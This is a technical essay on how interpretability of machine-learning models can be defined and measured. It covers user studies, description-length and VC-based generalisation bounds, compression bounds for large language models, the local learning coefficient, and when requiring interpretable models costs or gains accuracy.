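In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at which kind of size matters. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some rule sets also defined new concepts, combinations of conditions that the rules then used. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly.

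| Change to the rules | Meals (seconds) | Medicines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Both effects of concepts were statistically significant in both settings. After correction for multiple tests, the effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. A new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines, so counting lines would miss most of the difficulty. The naming result is surprising because naming a recurring idea is standard advice for making rules or programs clearer. It is also direct evidence that two written forms of the same logic can differ in difficulty.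 Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. They also cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable than smaller ones.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so the difficulty probably slowed them down instead of causing errors. If a definition fixes the permitted error but not the time, every rule set in this study, from two lines to ten, is about equally interpretable.

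The task matters as well. In the experiment on length, counterfactual questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) divides the task more finely, into a set of small tests. The pass rate was 90% for predicting an output when every feature is non-zero, 48% for counting the features that have a real effect, and 27% for predicting what happens when two features change at once. Another test, with a pass rate of 67%, measures only whether the model can be evaluated within a set number of operations, which is again a matter of size. Only an experiment on people can show whether they would find the same questions hard.

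### Improvement in the reader

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, define interpretability by what a reader gains from a model. The reader, which they call the target model, need not be human. They argue that a model nobody can read may still yield a simple insight. Their example is a neural network that learned to tell malware from ordinary code with excellent accuracy. It turned out to rely mainly on the programmers' comments, which were missing or badly written in malware.

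Let $M$ be the target model, for instance a linear one, and $e_M$ its expected error on some task. A procedure, possibly drawing on a complex model, turns $M$ into a new model $M'$ of the same class. The procedure is $\delta$-interpretable if

$$e_{M'} \le \delta \cdot e_M.$$

If a procedure lowers a linear model's error from 20% to 15%, it is 0.75-interpretable. Smaller values are better, and a value above 1 means the procedure raised the model's error.

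Because $M'$ must stay in the same class, the information has to come in a form the target model can use. In one of their examples, a complex model predicts health costs from 264 groups of diagnoses, and the target is a linear model with 32 broader groups. Information that two diagnoses interact would not improve the linear model, because it cannot represent an interaction.

When the reader is a program, mathematicians can work with every term in the definition. In experiments on handwritten digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues also found a version of claim A that doesn't involve people: the most complex model was not necessarily the best teacher, and a teacher's complexity relative to the student mattered as well as its accuracy.

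The definition's weakness is that it measures performance on the task, not knowledge of the model. A procedure that ignores the complex model and supplies better weights from elsewhere also qualifies. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 5% of her patients, and nobody could do better because the symptoms don't determine the diagnosis in those cases. No procedure could achieve a $\delta$ below 1 for her, even if it taught her exactly how the network works. In the apartment study's first experiment, participants with a model predicted ordinary prices better than those without one, and seeing the weights made no meaningful difference, so the black box was about as interpretable as the readable model when measured by $\delta$.

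*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017) has nearly the same definition, but it calls the complex model $\delta$-interpretable if some suitable procedure exists. A model could then be interpretable even though nobody had found the procedure. *TIP* calls the procedure itself interpretable, which is more useful to anyone who has to choose a procedure.

### A sequence of simple steps

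People usually read a tree from the top down and a linear model one weight at a time. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on this habit. It starts from the simplest model, such as a linear model with all weights at zero, and allows a fixed kind of step, such as changing one weight or adding one split. A model's complexity is the smallest number of steps needed to reach it. This is the number of non-zero weights for a linear model and the number of splits for a tree. Size in a fixed language is therefore a special case of this definition, with the permitted steps acting as the language.

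Counting steps misses something, however. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees that classify 50 iris flowers. Each has three splits and gets two flowers wrong. In one tree the first split already separates the species fairly well, while in the other the first split is nearly useless by itself and only makes sense after the later ones. To tell such trees apart, they add up the errors of all the models along the way. If $c(m_k)$ is the error of the model after step $k$, the loss of a model $m$ is

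$$L_\gamma(m) = \min_{\text{paths to } m} \; \sum_k \gamma^k \, c(m_k),$$

and a lower loss means a more interpretable model. When $\gamma$ is very large, the model with the fewest steps wins. When it is close to zero, what matters most is how good the first step is.

Their example is a formula that estimates a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, with both measurements put on a common scale. Its mean squared error is 0.25. Introducing height first gives an intermediate model with error 1.13, so with $\gamma = 1$ the total is 1.38. Introducing weight first gives an intermediate model with error 4.74, which makes the absurd claim that heavier children are younger, and the total is 4.99. A three-step route starts with a height coefficient of 1.70, adds weight, then corrects the height coefficient to 2.12. Its total is about 1.28, lower than that of either two-step route.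 A good teacher would plausibly introduce the formula this way.

It is only an account, though, because Bertsimas and colleagues did not derive $\gamma$ from experiments on readers. Parity also does badly under this definition. If each step adds one more bit to the count, the rule takes 20 steps. The first 19 models do no better than a coin toss, so with $\gamma = 1$ the loss is 9.5, even though one sentence can explain the rule. The definition is also a problem for testing claim C (gaining accuracy means losing interpretability), because the sum includes the final model's error. If two models have equally good earlier steps, the more accurate one automatically counts as more interpretable. Anyone testing for a tradeoff would want to measure accuracy and interpretability separately.

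### Which definition to use

Other definitions are based on whether a model has a short approximation, how much an explanation reveals about the model, or how much computation it takes to answer a question about it. For proofs, size in a stated language is the most practical starting point, as long as whoever uses it also names the reader and the task it stands in for. The experiments support using size when laypeople predict the output of small models. They also suggest that a measure of size should give new concepts much more weight than extra lines. They give no reason to expect that a small model will help people notice its mistakes.

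| Definition | Reader | Task | Budget | Permitted error | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size in a fixed language | Not stated | Not stated | Maximum size | Not stated | A written form, or a function through its smallest form |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | A person | Work out the output | "Reasonable" time | Not stated | A written form |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | A person | Explain each part | Not stated | Not stated | A written form |
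| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Not stated | Foresee how training will behave | Not stated | Not stated | A training procedure |
| Forward simulation test (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | The people recruited | Predict the output | Set by the experimenter | Set by the experimenter | A written form or an explanation |
| $\delta$-interpretability (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | A target model or a person | Perform the original task | The target's class | $\delta$ times the earlier error | A procedure |
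| Interpretable steps (Bertsimas and colleagues) | Not stated | Follow the model step by step | Maximum loss $L_\gamma$ | Not stated for the reader | A model, given a choice of steps |

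## Choosing a measure of complexity

For people reading small models, the best simple measure of complexity is size, with extra weight for new concepts. Learning theorists instead measure complexity to bound how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error. If one measure served both purposes, lowering it would make a model easier to read and make its training error a more reliable guide to its error on new data. We can test each existing measure by checking whether a low value makes a model easier to read.

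### Capacity belongs to a class

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity describe classes of functions, so they cannot rank two trained models. As Skalse notes, a class of $N$ functions has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 N$, because shattering $d$ points takes $2^d$ different functions. A class that contains just one neural network therefore has a VC dimension of 0, whether the network has ten weights or ten billion. This is the right value for learning theory, because if someone fixes a network before collecting any data, it has not been fitted to the sample. Its error on the sample is then a fair estimate of its error on new data, even if nobody understands the network.

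The functions that output 1 where $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive have the opposite problem. Each one is a pattern of equal stripes that is easy to picture, but the class has infinite VC dimension. For example, to give the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 1, 0 and 1, we can set $\theta = 101\pi$. Then $\theta x$ is $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$, and the sines are positive, negative and positive.

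The number 101 comes from the labels. Its last digit is always 1. Moving left, each further digit is 0 if the next label is 1, and 1 if the next label is 0, which gives 0101. The same method works for any labels on any number of points in the series 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, …, so the class shatters sets of every size. But it uses one digit of $\theta$ per label, so matching a thousand arbitrary labels this way can take a $\theta$ with about a thousand digits. The "one-line" function is then effectively a lookup table for the labels. Counting the digits of $\theta$ captures this complexity, which a parameter count misses.

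### Scoring a single model

Vapnik and Chervonenkis connected capacity to individual models through structural risk minimisation. Before seeing the data, the analyst arranges function classes in a series, each containing the one before. A model's complexity is the capacity of the first class that includes it. For example, class $k$ could hold every classifier that outputs 1 on at most $k$ separate intervals of a line. This class has VC dimension $2k$, so a classifier with three intervals has complexity 6 and one with 50 intervals has complexity 100. The learner picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with complexity.

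Models with low scores are easier to read in this series only because the analyst sorted the classes by number of intervals, and three intervals are easier to take in than 50. Another analyst could start the series with a class containing one particular function with 1,000 intervals, which would then score 0. Any order is mathematically valid if the analyst chooses it before looking at the data.

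Description length, the number of bits needed to specify a model in a fixed code, gives each model its own score more directly. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, proved an early guarantee for learners that find a short rule with no training errors. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook has a more general version, which also covers models that make some training errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $m$ examples, every model $h$ with a description of $L$ bits satisfies

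$$R(h) - \hat R_S(h) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The proof starts with one model fixed in advance, for which the probability that the gap exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. We then allow each model a share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L}$ of the total failure probability $\delta$, so that models with short descriptions get large shares, and solve for $t$ to get the formula. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no model's description is the beginning of another's. The numbers $2^{-L}$ then add up to at most 1, so the probability that the guarantee fails for at least one model is at most $\delta$.

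With $\delta = 0.05$, the largest possible gaps are:

| Description length | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 200 bits | 0.084 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 5.9 | 0.59 |

A 200-bit model with a training error of 10% on 10,000 examples therefore has an error of at most about 18.4% on new data, a gap of 0.084. For a million-bit model, the bound on the gap is 5.9, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.084 would take about 49 million examples.

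Suppose that one 200-bit description is a rule list and another is an obfuscated program. Both get the same bound of 0.084, although only the rule list is easy to read. Shortening a description can even make it harder to read, as happens when someone strips the comments and meaningful variable names from a program or compresses a text file.

Description length is a property of a single model, but it depends on the code, which the analyst is also free to choose. The analyst could let the single bit 0 stand for one enormous network and begin every other description with a 1. The network then has a description length of one bit and a bound of 0.014. This code is legitimate if the analyst chose it before seeing the data, for the same reason that a class of one network has VC dimension 0.

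### Simplicity and accuracy

Pedro Domingos (1999) argued in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* that the Occam bound does not prove that simple models are more accurate. If it did, requiring an interpretable model might not reduce accuracy. Domingos distinguished two principles that are both called Occam's razor. Under the first, if two models have the same error on new data, we should prefer the simpler one because simplicity is good in itself. Under the second, if two models have the same *training* error, we should prefer the simpler one because it will probably be more accurate on new data. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second.

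Domingos objected that the theorems' guarantees come from considering few models, and those few need not be simple. The network with the one-bit description is an extreme case. A bound also only limits how high the error can be. If a 200-bit model and a 2,000-bit model have the same training error, the shorter one has the lower bound, but the longer one may still have the lower error on new cases. He cited experiments in which Geoffrey Webb added branches to decision trees without changing their training errors, and the larger trees usually predicted new cases better.

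Domingos was right that the theorem alone doesn't favour simple models. An argument for them also needs a premise about the world, and Wilson (2025) supplies one in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He cites evidence that real-world data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program could produce them, and that large neural networks tend to learn functions that are simple in this sense. If so, preferring short programs will usually help. But these programs are short when written in a programming language, or when the network's architecture is taken as given, and Wilson's argument doesn't require that a person can read them.

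### Why counting parameters fails

Before the success of modern neural networks, the usual advice was that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. Peter Bartlett (1998) showed that this could be far too pessimistic, in a paper whose title includes the phrase *The Size of the Weights is More Important than the Size of the Network*. Consider a network with $n$ inputs and one hidden layer, in which the weights entering each unit have absolute values that add up to at most $A$. Bartlett bounded its error on new data by an estimate based on the training data plus a term of order

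$$A^3\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}},$$

leaving out logarithms of $A$ and $m$. The number of hidden units doesn't appear.

$A$ is useful for explaining generalisation, but it doesn't measure how many units a reader has to examine. If we replace any hidden unit with ten copies and give each copy a tenth of the original output weight, the network computes the same function and $A$ is unchanged, but the reader has ten units to examine instead of one.

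*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known evidence against parameter counts. It reports that image-recognition networks could fit a standard set of training photographs perfectly even after the labels were replaced with random ones. Nothing learned from random labels can help on new images, so those networks could only guess. The same kinds of network did well on new images after training on the true labels. The parameter count was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why one network generalised and the other didn't. Capacity can't explain the difference either, because a class that can fit random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, and adding 1 to the training error gives a vacuous bound.

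Wilson notes that description length, unlike capacity, can distinguish the two networks. We can check this with the Occam bound. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Describing 50,000 random labels almost always takes about 166,000 bits, because each label carries about 3.3 bits and there is no pattern to exploit. For 166,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the bound is above 1. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter description. Wilson cites earlier work that compressed a network with millions of parameters enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on new CIFAR-10 images.

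He also uses polynomials to show that a model with many parameters need not overfit. He compared a polynomial of degree 2, an ordinary one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty on its coefficients that grew with the power of $x$. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two. The penalty lets the model use the high powers when they improve the fit enough and keeps their coefficients small otherwise. A reader still has to interpret 16 coefficients, and dropping the tiny ones would leave only an approximation of the model.

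### Compressing language models

Language models are the hardest test for these bounds because they have so many parameters. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds for pretrained language models that were better than random guessing of the next token (a word or part of a word). Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the researchers counted each document as one example. This left few examples relative to the size of the models, and they had to compress the models so severely that the generated text was ungrammatical.

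A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as a data point. This let them use models stored at two bits per weight, which still write well. They evaluated the bounds for LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The model with 7 billion parameters picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time, and the one with 70 billion at most 58.3%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The larger model's guarantee is worse because its file is larger. At exactly two bits per weight, the Occam formula adds about 6 percentage points to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger's. The guarantee covers new continuations of the passages in the data set, but not new passages.

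PAC-Bayes bounds can reduce the number of bits further by describing a range of good models instead of one exact model. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1, and any value from 0.25 to 0.375 works equally well. Specifying that range takes three bits, while specifying a value to six decimal places takes about 20. The bound then applies to the average error of models drawn from the range.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss on new text for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computing. Loss here is in nats per token, and it is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. In a typical case with three bits per parameter, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats. The training loss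 is about 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the bound is informative but loose.

If a code stores every weight at two or three bits, the description grows with the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A "student" model generates numbered candidates for its own training data, using a random-number generator with a known seed. A "teacher" model, usually trained on real data, picks which candidate the student learns from. Anyone who has the student's starting weights, the seed and the list of chosen numbers can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. Each choice takes few bits to record when the teacher and student nearly agree, however many parameters they have.

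With this code, the number of bits needed to reach the same loss fell as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduced the bits needed. Eight networks with 77 million parameters each took fewer bits in total to match the final loss of a single such network than that network did. Qiu and colleagues caution that part of the advantage comes from the extra computation that larger models use during coding, so a more efficient code might shorten the descriptions of smaller models too. They calculate the length of the code without producing it, because finding the right candidates can take far too long.

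These results show more clearly than the obfuscated program does that description length and readability are different things. Combining eight networks gives a reader eight times as many weights, yet the description gets shorter. The description is a list of numbers that pick out samples from a random-number generator. Someone who read the whole list would learn nothing about how the model works without rerunning the training.

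A description can also be short because it leaves out something enormous that it depends on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of models trained further on tasks with checkable answers, counts only the bits needed to describe the change from the pretrained model. This is reasonable for bounding the error after the extra training, but a reader who understood the change would still have to understand the billions of weights it modifies.

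Someone who only needs a guarantee of accuracy does not need a measure of complexity. With 10,000 test examples that were not used in training, the Occam formula with $L = 0$ gives a gap of about 0.012, whatever the size of the model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares sets of weights added to language models that grade other models' answers. Sets whose description lengths differed a thousandfold received similar guarantees from held-out data when they performed similarly. So a hospital does not need a short model to know how accurate its model is on patients like those in its test set. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why training on a limited sample works at all.

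### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a measure of how freely a network's trained weights could vary. It is based on the region of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

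With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region runs from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and a loss of $(u+v)^2$. Only the sum affects the loss, so $\lambda$ is still $1/2$. When the data pin down all $d$ weights of a model, $\lambda = d/2$, and any freedom in the weights lowers it.

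The coefficient is directly linked to description length, because picking out a region that takes up a fraction $\varepsilon^\lambda$ of the space requires about $\lambda \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. A model with a low coefficient should therefore be easy to compress. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Over much of training, the estimated coefficient had a linear relationship with how far the weights could be compressed by storing them less precisely. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, so this agreement is also a useful check on the estimates.

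The coefficient has the same weakness as description length when used to measure readability. Suppose someone scrambles a network's weights with a smooth, reversible formula and builds the unscrambling formula into the network. Near the trained weights, the scrambling stretches or squeezes volumes by a bounded factor, so the coefficient $\lambda$, which is an exponent, doesn't change. The scrambled network still computes the same function, but it is much harder to read.

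The coefficient might still show researchers which parts of a network to examine. Ji and colleagues tested this on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They switched off and altered parts of the model, and identified 26 of its 144 components as a circuit for choosing the right closing bracket. They estimated the coefficient of every component and compared it with how much the model's predictions changed when they switched that component off. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical orderings. It fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit.

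The 0.64 is a promising result for one model and one artificial task, but it shows only that components with higher coefficients tended to matter more to the output, not that they were easier or harder to understand. The result also weakened when Ji and colleagues followed the model through training. A related count of the directions that the data pin down had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. The circuit's components had become more important by getting stronger in directions that were already pinned down, which doesn't change the count.

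Estimating the coefficient is difficult too. The standard method averages the loss over random settings near the trained weights. Ji and colleagues found that this method moved each of the Pythia model's weights by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, so the settings were no longer near the trained weights in any useful sense. They avoided this by using only settings that preserved the predictions. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, lists as an open problem whether such coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty.

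### Counting concepts

A complexity measure could come closer to readability if its code were built from units that people understand. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) moves in this direction. It bounds a language model's error by way of a simplified version that uses at most $P$ concepts from a list of $M$. The complexity term depends on the number of ways to choose them, whose logarithm is at most

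$$P \ln\!\left(\frac{eM}{P}\right).$$

Specifying which 100 of 10,000 concepts are chosen takes about 560 nats, or 810 bits. With 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this adds about 0.17 to the bound. The bound also includes terms for the differences between the simplified version and the original model.

Using fewer concepts lowers the complexity term and should also help a reader, since new concepts slowed participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments. But the formula accounts only for choosing a concept from the list, not for explaining it. A concept that nobody can put into words adds the same complexity as "this token is a number", so the measure tracks readability only if people can understand the concepts on the list.

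## Calculating what an interpretability requirement costs in accuracy

No measure of complexity so far reliably tracks how hard a model is to read, but Dziugaite and colleagues can still analyze how requiring interpretability affects accuracy, because they leave its definition open. They suppose that someone has already judged every model in a class $H$ to be interpretable or not, and write $H_I$ for the set judged interpretable. They then compare a learner that picks the model with the lowest training error from all of $H$ with one that has to pick from $H_I$. Many of their conclusions hold for every possible $H_I$, because they use only the fact that $H_I$ is a subset of $H$.

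The judgement can take many forms. If $H$ contains decision trees, $H_I$ might be the trees with at most five levels; if $H$ contains neural networks, $H_I$ might be those without a hidden layer, which are linear models. For image classifiers, a panel could look at the parts of each picture that most influence a network's answer, and approve the networks for which those parts look sensible. The theory applies to that set even though nobody could write a formula for it. The judgement may depend on the task, the audience and data held out from training, but not on the training sample, because the uniform-convergence bound requires a class fixed in advance.

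### A cost, no cost or a gain

Let $\hat h$ be the model learned from $H$ and $h^*$ the best model in $H$, and let $\hat h_I$ and $h_I^*$ be their counterparts in $H_I$. Each learned model's error on new data is the approximation error of its class plus an estimation error. Subtracting one total from the other gives the accuracy cost:

$$R(\hat h_I) - R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\big[R(h_I^*) - R(h^*)\big]}_{\text{rise in approximation error}} - \underbrace{\big[(R(\hat h) - R(h^*)) - (R(\hat h_I) - R(h_I^*))\big]}_{\text{fall in estimation error}}$$

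Restricting $H$ to $H_I$ can't lower the approximation error, because every model in $H_I$ is also in $H$. The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and error on new data for any model in the class. For the same reason, that largest gap can't be bigger in $H_I$ than in $H$. The VC dimension can't be bigger either, since $H$ shatters every set of points that $H_I$ shatters.

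Restricting the learner from $H$ to $H_I$ can only lower the upper bound on the estimation error, but the estimation error itself may still go up. Suppose $H_I$ contains two models, with errors of 40% and 45%, and $H$ also contains a perfect one. A learner with 100 examples and all of $H$ will almost certainly pick the perfect model, so its estimation error is practically zero. A learner restricted to $H_I$ will sometimes pick the 45% model over the 40% one.

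A hypothetical lender illustrates how the total can be positive or negative. It lends in 1,000 postcodes that are equally common among its borrowers. In 900 of them, 20% of borrowers default, and in the other 100, 80% do. $H$ contains every way of labelling each postcode "repay" or "default", but the judge has approved only two of these labellings, "repay" everywhere and "default" everywhere. The best labelling in $H$ misclassifies 20% of borrowers, and "repay" everywhere misclassifies 26%.

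The learner that can use all of $H$ labels each postcode with the most common outcome in its past records. When that outcome is misleading, the learner is wrong about 80% of the borrowers there instead of 20%. The learner restricted to $H_I$ will almost always predict "repay" for every postcode.

| Records per postcode | Misleading majorities | Error, all of $H$ | Error, $H_I$ | Accuracy cost (points) |
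|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32.0% | 26% | −6.0 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 26.2% | 26% | −0.2 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 23.5% | 26% | +2.5 |
| Very many | 0% | 20.0% | 26% | +6.0 |

The requirement improves accuracy when there is little data, makes almost no difference with three records per postcode, and reduces accuracy with more. Dziugaite and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Once there are far more examples than the VC dimension of $H$, both estimation errors are small, and the accuracy lost is roughly the rise in approximation error. That loss is negligible if some interpretable model is about as good as the best in $H$. With less data, the requirement may reduce overfitting by more than it raises the approximation error. How much data is enough depends on how rich $H$ is on the data that actually occur, so a class with a huge VC dimension may still need few examples.

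An analyst who measured the cost on the training data would miss the gain. With one record per postcode, the unrestricted list has a training error of zero and "repay" everywhere has about 26%, so the requirement appears to raise error by 26 points when it actually lowers it by six. Fazelpour states the cost in terms of training loss, which a restriction can never lower. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out a related advantage of simple classes: their training error is a fairly reliable guide, so an analyst who has chosen a poor class will probably notice.

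Restricting a medical risk score to a few small whole-number points makes it easy for a doctor to add up and also limits how many different scores are possible. With ten features and whole-number weights from −5 to 5, the weights can be chosen in about 26 billion ways. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) contains a bound that depends on the natural logarithm of this count, which is only about 24.

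### Comparing the guarantees

In practice nobody knows the default rates in advance, so one might compare the guarantees for the two classes instead. Suppose $H_I$ has a VC dimension of 10 and its best model has an error of 5%, while $H$ has a VC dimension of 10,000 and a best error of 2%. Without the constants and the confidence term, the bound for each class is its best error plus $\sqrt{\mathrm{VCdim}/m}$.

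| Examples | Bound for $H_I$ | Bound for $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.3% | 12% |
| 10.4 million | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 100 million | 5.03% | 3% |

The bounds cross where the difference between the two square-root terms equals the three-point difference in best error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000} - \sqrt{10}}{\sqrt m} = 0.03, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx 10.4 \text{ million}.$$

Below that number the interpretable class has the better guarantee, but these guarantees are only upper bounds, and the class with the smaller bound can still have the larger error. In the lender's example, $H$ has a VC dimension of 1,000 and $H_I$ has a VC dimension of 1, so the same formula gives a crossover at about 260,000 records, while the actual errors cross just above 3,000. A lender that relied on the formula would keep the simple rule until it had more than 80 times the data it needed to do better.

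The comparison is even less useful for large neural networks, because they often do far better than such bounds suggest. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reports that when a network is too small, minimising the training error can miss good settings of its weights. Choosing a smaller network could therefore increase the estimation error.

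It is easier to show that requiring interpretability reduces accuracy than to show that it doesn't. To show that the best interpretable model is at least three percentage points worse than the best in $H$, an analyst needs one good model from $H$, tested on new data, and a lower bound on the error of every model in $H_I$. That bound is feasible if $H_I$ is a simple class. To show that the gap is at most three points, the analyst needs a lower bound on the error of every model in $H$. According to *Are all models wrong?* (2025), such bounds are hard to get for a very rich class without assumptions about the data. The analyst doesn't need those assumptions when an interpretable model is nearly perfect. If its error is 1%, no other model can beat it by more than one point.

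### When the larger class contains a nearly perfect model

The $\sqrt{\mathrm{VCdim}/m}$ term is too pessimistic when the best model in a class makes hardly any mistakes. The training error of a model with true error $R$ typically varies between samples by about $\sqrt{R(1-R)/m}$. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.5 percentage points for a model that is wrong half the time, but only 0.01 for one that is wrong once in 10,000 cases. Identifying a nearly perfect model therefore takes much less data.

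Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give a bound that takes this into account. If $\tau$ is the best error in a class with VC dimension $d$, the estimation error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, d \ln(1/\tau)}{m}} + \frac{d \ln(m/d)}{m},$$

leaving out the confidence terms. When $\tau$ is zero only the second part remains. It shrinks almost in proportion to $1/m$, a "fast rate", so ten times the data cuts it almost tenfold. At the usual slow rate, ten times the data cuts the bound only about threefold.

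With constants dropped again, this formula lowers the crossover in the 5% and 2% example from 10.4 million examples to about 3.7 million. If the best model in $H$ makes no errors, the crossover falls to about 870,000.

Dziugaite and colleagues warn that losing the fast rate can outweigh the benefit of a smaller class. Suppose there are a million examples, $H$ has a VC dimension of 2,000 and contains a perfect model, and $H_I$ has half the VC dimension but its best model has 5% error. The formula gives an estimation error of about 1.2 points for $H$ and 1.9 for $H_I$. The guarantee on estimation error is therefore worse for $H_I$ despite its smaller capacity, and its approximation error is also five points higher.

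Hanneke and colleagues also prove that requiring a particular form of model can increase the amount of data needed. For some classes, any learner that must return a member of the class has an estimation error about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$ times larger than necessary. When the best error $\tau$ is 5%, this factor is about 1.7. Their algorithm avoids the extra error by combining several members of the class. It finds pairs of good models that disagree, then uses one model for the inputs on which some pair disagrees and another for the rest. If the class consists of short rule lists, the combination will usually not be a short rule list. Requiring a single readable model can therefore reduce accuracy even when no model of any kind is more accurate than the best readable one.

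### When the readable model is too hard to find

So far the learner has always found the model with the lowest training error. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David in which requiring a readable form makes finding that model intractable. The data have $n$ yes-or-no features, and the readable models are three-term DNF formulas, which are satisfied when every condition in at least one of three lists holds. For example, a bank might approve applicants who have a job and no debts, or own a house and have savings, or have a guarantor.

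Each of the $n$ features can appear in each of the three lists as it is, negated, or not at all, so there are at most $3^{3n}$ formulas. With 20 features, if one of the formulas is perfect, the bound for finite classes guarantees an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence from about 1,400 examples, so the obstacle is not a lack of data.

The difficulty is finding a formula that fits the examples. Juba and Lu (2015), in *Theory of Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*, show that this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems in time polynomial in their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even algorithms that make random choices cannot learn an accurate three-term formula in polynomial time unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a limited, one-sided chance of error.

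The learning problem becomes easy if the answer may take another form. The formula "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$)" is equivalent to

$$(a \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (a \text{ or } d) \text{ and } (b \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (b \text{ or } d).$$

In the same way, any three-term formula is equivalent to a list of triples, each with one condition from each term, where at least one condition in every triple must hold. With 20 features there are 40 possible conditions and 64,000 triples. The learner starts with all of them and crosses out every triple that some approved applicant fails. It never crosses out a triple from the true formula, so every rejected applicant still fails at least one remaining triple, and the list fits all the data.

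The list is much harder to read than the three-term formula. A formula with five conditions in each term has 15 conditions, but it expands into 125 triples, and the learned list may keep thousands more that are consistent with the data. Learning the list also takes more data. There are up to $2^{64{,}000}$ possible lists, so the same guarantee now requires about 890,000 examples. The three-term formula needs far fewer examples, but finding it may take far too long. The bank also can't expect to learn the long list first and then shorten it, because a fast method for turning the list into an accurate three-term formula would solve the learning problem that is intractable unless RP = NP.

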